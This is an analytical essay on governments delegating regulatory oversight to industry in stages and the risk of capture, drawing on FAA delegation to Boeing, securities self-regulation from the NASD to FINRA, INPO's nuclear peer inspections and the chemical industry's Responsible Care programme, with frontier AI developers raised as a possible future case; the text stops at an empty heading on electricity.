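# Handing regulatory oversight to industry in stages, and the risk of capture

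## What staged delegation is and where it can be captured

In staged delegation, a government transfers oversight tasks to an industry or firm in steps, each conditional on performance in the previous one. At the American aircraft maker Boeing, employees sign the certificates confirming that each new airliner is safe to operate on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency withdrew that power for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. It partly restored the power in September 2025 and fully restored it in July 2026, when it reported eight months of comparable findings whether Boeing or the government signed (FAA, 2026).

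In this arrangement, the FAA is the supervisor, the public agency that oversees the work and can overrule whoever does it. Boeing's certification unit is the delegate. Similar arrangements exist in securities trading, nuclear power, banking, auditing and building control, and the same question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Delegating in stages is appealing because the delegate gains authority as it earns trust and loses authority when it loses that trust. But someone has to decide what counts as earning trust, and the industry has a strong incentive to influence that decision.

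### Why governments hand tasks over

People who build a product usually know more about it than the officials who inspect it, and a government that keeps its distance lacks much of that knowledge. Reiss (2014) says that close ties between agencies and industry bring better information, higher compliance and fewer unintended harms, and that a hostile relationship has drawbacks of its own.

The gap in expertise between agencies and industry persists because industry pays more. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) imagines an agency employee across the table from a bank's lawyer who earns several times as much. An agency on civil-service salaries will struggle to hire many such people, but it can in effect borrow their expertise by letting their employers do the oversight work.

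Speed weighs most where the technology changes quickly. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe the lag between innovation at the pace of industry labs and governance at the pace of politics, and they doubt that the public sector will ever build the tools needed to check AI systems. (Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company, so one of the two has an employer with a stake in the answer.)

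The efficiency argument for delegation is largely about inspectors' time. When the FAA (2025) let Boeing sign some certificates again, it said the change would put more of its own inspectors at critical assembly stages, where they could watch mechanics work and study trends. It did not estimate how much money this would save, but inspectors who spend the day on final paperwork cannot also observe assembly.

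### Four tasks, four kinds of delegate and a ladder

Oversight consists of at least four tasks: writing the rules, testing the product to produce evidence about it, finding compliance by judging whether that evidence satisfies the rules, and punishing violations. A government can transfer one of these tasks and keep the rest. Hadfield and Clark group the conventional tools as written requirements, monitoring and penalties. Splitting monitoring into testing and finding compliance is useful because different people can do each.

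Boeing's certificates are narrow findings of compliance, each covering a single aircraft. The trade publication Airways noted in July 2026 that Boeing had not gained the power to certify the design of the 737 MAX or the 787. When an industry is said to "regulate itself", it helps to ask which of the four tasks it holds.

Rule-writing is the strongest candidate for a reserved function, a task the government never delegates, because how much accident risk to accept in return for cheaper or faster products is a political choice. Hadfield and Clark see a "democratic deficit" when industry standards bodies make that choice. Yet their own scheme would delegate part of rule-writing. Governments would set the outcomes, and private regulators would write the detailed requirements meant to produce them.

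The delegate can take several forms, including an in-house unit like the one Boeing has under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets company units perform certification work for the agency. According to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, the unit operates separately within the company, and its designated employees act with FAA authority, although they still work for Boeing.

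An industry body is separate from any single firm. If it writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a supervisor, it is called a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and it may hold all four tasks at once. A third-party auditor is an outside private checker, often chosen and paid by the firm it checks. Hadfield and Clark would extend that model much further by requiring companies to buy regulatory services from a government-licensed private regulator.

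The remaining kind of delegate is the firm's own management system, the procedures by which a company looks for hazards and deals with them. It is easy to overlook because no one in it is officially appointed as a delegate. A supervisor that relies on such a system spends more of its time checking whether the procedures work and less examining the product. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent is the safety function, the staff and procedures that test the firm's products and can object to their release.

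Whatever the task and whoever the delegate, the stages run from full government control to something quite remote:

1. The government checks everything. After the grounding of the 737 MAX, the FAA kept the certificates for all newly built aircraft of that type and undertook to review each one in person.
2. The government keeps the hard parts and leaves the routine to the delegate. Before it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerting and other novel, complex or safety-critical matters.
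3. Government and delegate both do the task, and the supervisor compares the results. In a parallel run they examine the same items separately. Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks, which is a looser comparison, since each side signed for different aircraft.
4. The delegate does the task and the government samples the work through inspections and audits, as the FAA has done with Boeing's certificates since 20 July 2026.
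5. The government checks only the checker. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme it would license private regulators, audit them against the required outcomes, and leave the companies to them.

A stage gate is the test a delegate must pass to move to the next stage and receive more authority. A take-back is the withdrawal of some or all of the delegated authority. It can skip stages, as it did for the 737 MAX in 2019. A firm can be at different stages for different work. In August 2026, for example, the FAA was only sampling Boeing's certificates but had just finished a far more intrusive review of the MAX-7's design.

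Agencies have sometimes been slow to recognise that supervising delegates is a job in its own right. The FAA did not set up its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office, which is meant to keep its oversight of the companies it delegates to consistent, until 2019, after a 2018 act of Congress required it.

### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in it.

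Stigler asked why the powerful American oil industry preferred import quotas to a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. He answered that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas quotas protected the existing firms. He hypothesized more generally that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also found that Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

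Examples like the truck limits are hard to explain innocently, but most cases are less clear. Stigler generally inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find, because every regulation moves money around and a search for winners will nearly always turn one up. Under their narrower definition, capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests, whether in the text of the law or in its application.

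According to Carpenter and Moss, to establish capture one has to state what the public interest was in terms that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this test among American cases, but even there they find intent and action hard to prove. They concede that the test will miss some real capture, and accept this because they consider false diagnoses the more common error.

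People disagree about what the public interest is, and no test for capture can settle that disagreement. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, an article on how interest groups use the charge of capture, attributes the failure to find an objective measure to the value judgment involved in defining the public interest. A claim that an industry captured its own oversight is therefore only as sound as the account of the public interest it relies on.

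Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholesale replacement, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. For a delegated task, it matters too how well the government would have done the same work, because a weakly captured delegate might still outperform an agency that lacks the staff.

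Stigler worried about regulation that shuts out competitors, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which organized firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the legislation intended or the public interest would recommend. The two need different remedies, because repealing a captured licensing rule lets competitors in, while repealing a safety rule that the industry has already weakened removes the protection that remains. Delegation could in principle produce either kind of capture. A delegate that goes easy on its own firm weakens enforcement, while an industry body dominated by large firms could write requirements that only large firms can afford to meet.

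In cultural capture, by contrast, officials come to see matters as the industry does. According to Kwak, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people in their social networks. He describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive from out of town mistook an employee of the bank's existing federal regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

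Whether this is capture depends on the definition. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators toward the beliefs of those they regulate and push other viewpoints aside. This definition doesn't require industry intent. Carpenter and Moss would count a friendly climate of opinion as capture only if firms had deliberately cultivated it for private gain at the public's expense. Kwak takes a position between these two. He calls cultural capture one way in which capture can come about, but admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided the outcome.

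The stricter usage is safer for judging a delegation, but the cultural mechanisms still deserve attention. Inspectors who work for years inside a delegate's plant see more than visiting inspectors do, but they also make friends there. Kwak's research concerns officials, but group identity presumably influences the delegate's own staff more strongly, because their colleagues, salaries and promotions all come from the firm.

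### Where an industry can capture the delegation itself

Capture of the delegation means industry control over its terms: what the government hands over, what evidence it requires before handing over more, and whether it ever reverses the transfer. An industry can gain this control without changing any safety rule. This can happen at four points.

One point where capture can occur is the decision to delegate. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed major investment banks to use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion they hold against losses. Kwak notes that this gave the banks more freedom to operate on borrowed money. In exchange, the SEC received new powers to oversee them, but he writes that these "went essentially unused". Although the bargain looks bad in hindsight, Kwak warns against reading capture back into decisions of that era,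 because officials had plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. Showing that an industry captured the decision to delegate would take evidence of what the public interest required at the time and what the firms did to get their way.

The criteria for passing a gate offer a less visible opportunity for capture. Hadfield and Clark allow required outcomes to be set as numbers, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions that a system approves, or as principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. People can dispute what "reasonably" means, and the industry will usually bring more engineers and lawyers to the dispute than anyone else. A number is harder to weaken later, but an industry that helped choose it may have picked one it already meets. Criteria can also favor established firms. A gate that requires a large in-house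 safety staff would let them through and keep smaller rivals waiting for government inspectors. In the Boeing case, the FAA announced that the two sets of findings were comparable but did not say how much difference it would have accepted, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company passed comfortably or narrowly.

Even a sound criterion fails if the evidence is bad, and the delegate often supplies the evidence. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on agencies that depend on regulated firms for information and lack the means to examine it sceptically, and Wendy Wagner on firms that overwhelm regulators with complex submissions. In his starkest example, from before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings institutions, let the lender IndyMac backdate injections of capital. IndyMac therefore appeared better capitalized than it was and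 escaped additional restrictions. It was a regulated firm, not a delegate, but the same manoeuvre would work at any stage gate with a numerical threshold, because a false figure can meet the threshold without any change to the threshold itself.

Capture can also affect the decision to take authority back. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation from the industry. Taking authority back gives a company a strong motive to retaliate, because it publicly marks the company as unfit for trust. A supervisor's funding can also discourage it from acting. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded partly by fees from the institutions it oversaw, and in Kwak's account it seemed to court them with the promise of lax regulation. An agency in that position loses income if it drives a firm away.

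A supervisor's ability to take back a delegated task may matter as much as its willingness to do so. It can keep the legal right to resume the task long after the people who knew how to do it have retired or gone to work for the delegate. The FAA was able to have its own inspectors resume issuing Boeing's certificates, which are issued for one aircraft at a time at the end of production. It would be much harder for the agency to take back years of design analysis, or the testing of a technology that only its makers understand well.

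## Stock exchanges and brokers since 1934: self-regulation under growing federal control

Since 1934, private bodies in American securities markets have written rules, inspected firms, judged violations and punished offenders under a federal supervisor. Federal control was fairly loose at first because the stock exchanges already governed themselves when Congress created an agency to watch them. It usually tightened after failures that outsiders could see.

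### The shotgun behind the door

Before 1934, American courts treated the exchanges as private clubs whose members had agreed by contract to obey the rules. *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* (Jennings, 1964) describes two early chances to change this. In 1909 a New York State commission declined to bring the New York Stock Exchange under closer public control because it expected the exchange to prevent wrongdoing on its own. Shortly before the First World War, a congressional committee found that the exchange's authorities knew about manipulative trading and had done nothing effective to stop it. The committee recommended federal regulation, but the proposal failed.

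After the crash of 1929, the only remaining dispute was how far federal control would go. In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress left each exchange with the initial responsibility for policing its members. The exchanges already had this authority, and Congress built on it without first requiring them to show a good record. The Act made the SEC the exchanges' supervisor and let it alter their rules in twelve specified areas.

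William O. Douglas, who became chairman of the SEC in 1937, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulation. The government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hope never to use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him in an essay on whether Congress should copy the securities model for AI.

The threat of direct federal regulation worked when it was credible. According to the SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC*, the SEC called the exchanges' internal governments "negligent, archaic, and oligarchical" in January 1935, but hesitated to force change because it worried about the economic recovery. In January 1938 Douglas announced that the SEC would regulate the market with or without Wall Street's agreement. Two weeks later it banned short sales (sales of borrowed shares) except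 at a price above the last sale. This was the first rule the SEC had imposed on the exchanges unilaterally, and regional exchanges soon began to reorganize.

That firmness did not last. Jennings, who called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog", counted only one occasion in thirty years when it used its power to alter existing exchange rules. That was in 1941, when it overrode a New York Stock Exchange rule that restricted what members could do on rival regional exchanges. Otherwise it preferred to suggest changes and let the exchanges adopt them.

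In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which the SEC and an industry group had jointly sponsored. It extended self-regulation under SEC oversight to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with each other and with customers instead of on an exchange. The act led dealers to form the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. Membership was nominally voluntary, but members could deal with outside firms only on the terms they offered the general public, so most firms could not trade profitably unless they joined. At the end of 1962 the NASD had 4,771 members, or 83 percent of the broker-dealers registered with the SEC. Stigler would have called this a barrier to entry, but it also gave the NASD power over its members, since an expelled firm would lose much of its business.

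### From the Special Study to the 1975 amendments

The bull market of 1956 to 1962 exposed the weakness of this system. SEC staff who investigated the American Stock Exchange found what Jennings calls "a complete breakdown of industry self-regulation", along with ineffective oversight by the SEC. Congress had already ordered a broader inquiry in 1961, whose staff delivered the *Special Study of the Securities Markets* in 1963.

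The Special Study recommended keeping self-regulation, with the SEC changing an industry body's rules or regulating directly where that body fell short. It also recommended requiring brokers and dealers to join a self-regulatory organization and phasing in a ban on floor trading, in which exchange members buy and sell for their own accounts on the trading floor.

The fight over floor trading showed control shifting from the industry to the SEC. In March 1964 the New York Stock Exchange offered some changes, but the SEC judged them inadequate and proposed a federal rule. The exchange gave way in April. It would still write the detailed plan for floor trading, but it no longer had the final say, and anyone who broke the plan would now violate a federal rule.

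The SEC still had few ways to discipline an SRO that neglected its duties. In a later report on the NASD, the SEC (1996) said that before 1975 it could generally only end an SRO's registration or write new rules, so it seldom acted. It did start proceedings in the 1960s to withdraw the San Francisco Mining Exchange's registration, but a threat to close the New York Stock Exchange would have been much less believable.

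The SEC also had no general power to review how an exchange treated particular firms. A mistreated firm could go to court, but it could not simply appeal to the SEC. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that the SEC and the exchanges shared control over exchange members. It still held that the exchange broke antitrust law when it made a member cut its private wire to an outside dealer without giving the dealer a hearing.

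Congress rewrote the terms in the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975:

| Subject | Exchanges before 1975 | SROs after 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The SEC could alter exchange rules in twelve areas | SROs must file all rule changes, most changes need SEC approval, and the SEC can add to, delete or repeal existing rules |
| Discipline | The SEC had no general power of review | The SEC can review a final sanction on appeal or on its own initiative, and can reduce it or set it aside |
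| Failure to enforce | The SEC could end a registration or write new rules | The SEC can also censure an SRO, suspend it or limit its activities |

The middle range of penalties made it practical for the SEC to act against an SRO. The SEC censured the Philadelphia and Boston stock exchanges in 1980 and the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1989, in each case partly for weak surveillance or enforcement. In 1992 it obtained a $2 million penalty from a clearing company. All four bodies kept their delegated tasks.

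### How dealers captured the NASD

Even with its new powers, the SEC missed a serious failure at the NASD for years. The NASD owned Nasdaq, an electronic market it founded in 1971, and also regulated the dealers who traded there. These dealers, called market makers, post offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, is a cost to investors. Prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could in principle be as small as 12.5 cents.

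*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 1991 data on 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, so the spread on those stocks was at least 25 cents. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, which suggested that dealers were tacitly colluding.

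Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day.

SEC investigators then listened to thousands of hours of traders' telephone calls. They found that dealers had a convention of quoting only in even eighths when their own buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart. More than 80 percent of domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main tier, over 3,200 stocks, fitted this pattern. Traders who broke the convention received harassing calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them. Yet the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading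 system whose prices did not affect what they charged the public.

Some economists disputed the collusion explanation. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the distribution of price fractions to economic differences between the stocks. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes* tests that idea on 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchange. If these stocks had wide spreads because they were costlier to trade, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move. But spreads narrowed at once for the 239 stocks that had almost no odd-eighth quotes beforehand, and there was no such drop for the other stocks. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the market makers. The SEC accepted this but replied that a convention could harm investors even without an express agreement.

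Whichever side of that dispute is right, the NASD had good reason to investigate and didn't. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention and the telephone calls that enforced it, and decided that this "ethic" was a matter for a traders' trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive described the peer pressure in a memorandum to top management and recommended protecting dealers who narrowed their spreads. Management did not open an investigation. After Christie and Schultz's paper appeared, the NASD issued public denials and commissioned research to discredit it. The SEC also found that in one contract with an outside economist, the NASD had reserved the right to block publication for $1,000, because poor results might bring bad publicity.

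Market makers could cause this inaction. They dominated the Trading Committee, and firms that made markets held a majority on the committees central to discipline. NASD staff could not bring a disciplinary case until a committee of industry members authorized it, an arrangement the SEC compared to a grand jury. The same committees then judged the cases. Between 1991 and 1994, the NASD brought only six formal actions for refusing to trade at a quoted price against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It brought thirteen in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

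The NASD was much stricter with firms that competed with the market makers or cost them money. Market makers disliked brokers who made heavy use of the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small orders at the posted price. The NASD devoted substantial resources to pursuing SOES violations. In New York, a committee drawn largely from market-making firms delayed applicants likely to use the system and pushed for restrictions on them. The NASD thus showed both corrosive capture, by going easy on market makers, and entry-barrier capture, by obstructing their rivals.

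This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The Exchange Act supplied a standard of the public interest, enforcement departed from it in the industry's favor, and market makers actively sought some of the changes. But the NASD settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC was also investigating a failure that its own supervision had missed, which it partly conceded when it acknowledged that it too was responsible for overseeing the market. In 1963, the staff of the Special Study had already described dealers who dishonored quotations, cooperated instead of competing and kept spreads wide.

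In its August 1996 settlement order, the SEC (1996) censured the NASD and required fourteen undertakings. At least half the members of its governing boards and several key committees had to come from outside the industry. Regulatory staff alone would decide what to investigate and prosecute, so industry committees could no longer block cases. Lawyers would preside over disciplinary hearings. The NASD also had to build an electronic record of each order from receipt to execution and hire an independent consultant to report on its compliance. The SEC sought no fine because the NASD committed $100 million to surveillance and staffing.

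The SEC changed who controlled the NASD but left it in charge of its members. Taking back all of that oversight would have been daunting, since the SEC's *1996 Annual Report* counts about 8,500 broker-dealers and more than 530,000 registered representatives under its supervision.

### FINRA and the constitutional limit

The NASD had already separated its regulatory arm from Nasdaq within the organization, and in 2006 Nasdaq began operating as a separate exchange. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm that oversaw member firms, forming the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit corporation and now the only registered association for American broker-dealers. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). To count as independent,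 a governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm.

Congress did not adopt the Special Study's proposal for compulsory membership until 1983. FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms on a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees and is nearly as large as the SEC's (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA examines and investigates firms, and can impose fines, suspensions and permanent bars. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

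A private body with this much power raises a constitutional problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give coercive government power to a private party unless a public authority keeps the final say. But tighter government control makes the private body more like a government agency, whose officers must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, a law firm's account of the litigation, describes challengers making both arguments at once.

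The main test case came from Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customer funds and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop. The following year FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times and started a fast-track proceeding to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

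In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that all three judges agreed on this, but they split two to one on FINRA's wider authority. The majority stressed that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine. A case enforcing federal securities law might come out differently. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole fast-track proceeding.

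The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews fast-track expulsions before they take effect. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. She held that FINRA is a private body and "subordinate to the SEC". She also ruled that Alpine's claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

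That claim may be the more dangerous one for FINRA. In March 2026 a different appeals court rejected a challenge by Eric Smith, a brokerage owner whom FINRA had barred for life, because he had not raised his jury-trial argument before the SEC. But the majority indicated that the argument might have succeeded. One judge added that the old justification for private discipline, that brokers joined voluntarily, has been hard to defend since membership became compulsory. The following month, two brokerages and their chief executive filed a broader suit in Delaware.

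Courts and Congress have also pushed horseracing's private regulator toward closer federal control. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change them on its own initiative, much as the SEC can change FINRA's. The same court accepted that change in 2024 but ruled against the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the conflicting decisions and told the lower courts to reconsider, leaving open how much enforcement a private body may do before a public agency reviews it.

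### Has self-regulation become federal administration?

The Cato Institute concludes from this history that private regulators accumulate authority, demands for oversight grow, and self-regulation "gradually becomes federal administration by another name". It adds that the legal remedy undermines the purpose of delegating, because approvals and appeals bring back the delays that a private regulator was supposed to avoid.

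The claim is largely right about legal authority over rule-writing. In 1934 the exchanges set their own rules unless the SEC intervened, and now most rule changes need its approval first. Control is looser in practice. Thomas observes that the SEC rarely edits an SRO's rules, and that minor changes take effect at once, leaving the agency 60 days to reverse them. The industry body still usually writes the first draft, and the SEC responds to it.

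The claim is weakest for daily enforcement. FINRA decides which firms to examine, which leads to pursue and which charges to bring, and its own hearing officers reach the first verdict. In his *Alpine* dissent, which Carlton Fields quotes in *Piecing Alpine Together*, Walker objected that the SEC "does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications". He meant this as a constitutional complaint, but it is also good evidence that the work has stayed private. (Earlier in the same case he had described FINRA's activities as government-controlled from start to finish, which shows how hard it is to classify the arrangement.)

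Federal control has therefore grown most over decisions that produce a document for the SEC to review, such as a proposed rule, a final sanction or an expulsion. The NASD's worst failure produced no such document, because when its committee decided in 1990 to leave the pricing convention to a trade association, no rule changed and no firm had a penalty to appeal. The SEC can inspect an SRO and punish it for neglect, but it first has to discover the cases the SRO chose not to bring.

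## Industry safety bodies in nuclear power, chemicals and electricity since 1979

The NASD's neglect cost investors a few cents per share, and for years hardly anyone noticed. A reactor accident, a toxic leak or a blackout is much harder to overlook, and the public tends to blame the whole industry for it. Companies in nuclear power, chemicals and electricity therefore had a reason to police one another even if no government assigned them the task. All three industries set up bodies to do so, with very different results.

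### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

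The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept its own inspectors. INPO's inspections add to the government's, so INPO is not fully a delegate.

After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks on data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators in simulator exercises and, where possible, during real startups and shutdowns. INPO avoided checklists because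 it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 was expected to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former utility executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

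Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, could view the grades at INPO's office and charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equivalent level of oversight and would probably have put its cover at risk, and none had tried. INPO also matched industry salaries, so it avoided the pay gap between regulators and industry that Kwak describes. The utilities financed this through contributions based on the number of reactors they owned, and INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million.

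If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take its follow-up as far as the company's board, and the pressure can lead to new leadership or a shutdown, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained this authority only after senior executives reviewed the arrangement and decided to strengthen it.

INPO can also turn to the government. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

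### Can anyone verify INPO's success?

In the main scholarly account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes a transformation of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and credits much of the improvement to self-regulation. King and Lenox note that he also stressed the government's role, calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Outsiders have trouble checking this, because INPO discloses a plant's results only to utility chief executives and site managers. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, but INPO decides which problems are serious. When it shares a lesson with other utilities, it removes the name of the site. The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial plant since 1979, but meltdowns were rare before INPO existed too. The presidential commission had also called for stricter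 federal standards, so any improvement has at least two possible causes.

A plausible defense of secrecy is that a plant manager will probably tell a visiting engineer more if the conversation can't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality, numerical grades and insurance rates among the things that make its members accountable. He may be right, but his argument doesn't help outsiders judge whether INPO is effective. A government would need to see INPO's grades before using them to justify delegating more to the industry.

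The best-known failure came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Such damage builds up over years, but neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. A regulator behind the industry body provides some protection if that body goes easy on its members, but much less against a problem that both miss.

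### Chemicals: a code without penalties

Chemical companies faced similar public hostility but built a much weaker system. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian industry launched a program called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

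Members of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistent violations but had never done so.

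King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could do so because American factories have had to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A facility's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. This kept large plants and inherently dirty products from distorting the comparison.

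Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to join. From 1990 on, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly one standard deviation among comparable facilities. In absolute terms, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2.

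These figures don't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record at other times, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start and left them with less room to improve. But none of the analyses showed members improving faster than non-members, which was the programme's aim.

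King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. Membership made companies look alike, so a heavy polluter could join, share the programme's good name and relax its own efforts. The researchers suspect that the system needed explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who were independent of the industry but knew enough to judge a firm's performance. They acknowledge that a lack of data would make a study like theirs almost impossible in many industries. The contrast with INPO therefore calls for some caution, because the public could measure results only for the scheme that looks like a failure.

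The industry later added outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said in response to the research that a new management system had replaced the codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Outside verification addresses the complaint that companies graded themselves, but not necessarily the complaint about targets, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its management procedures even if its emissions stay flat.

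### Electricity: from peer pressure to federal penalties

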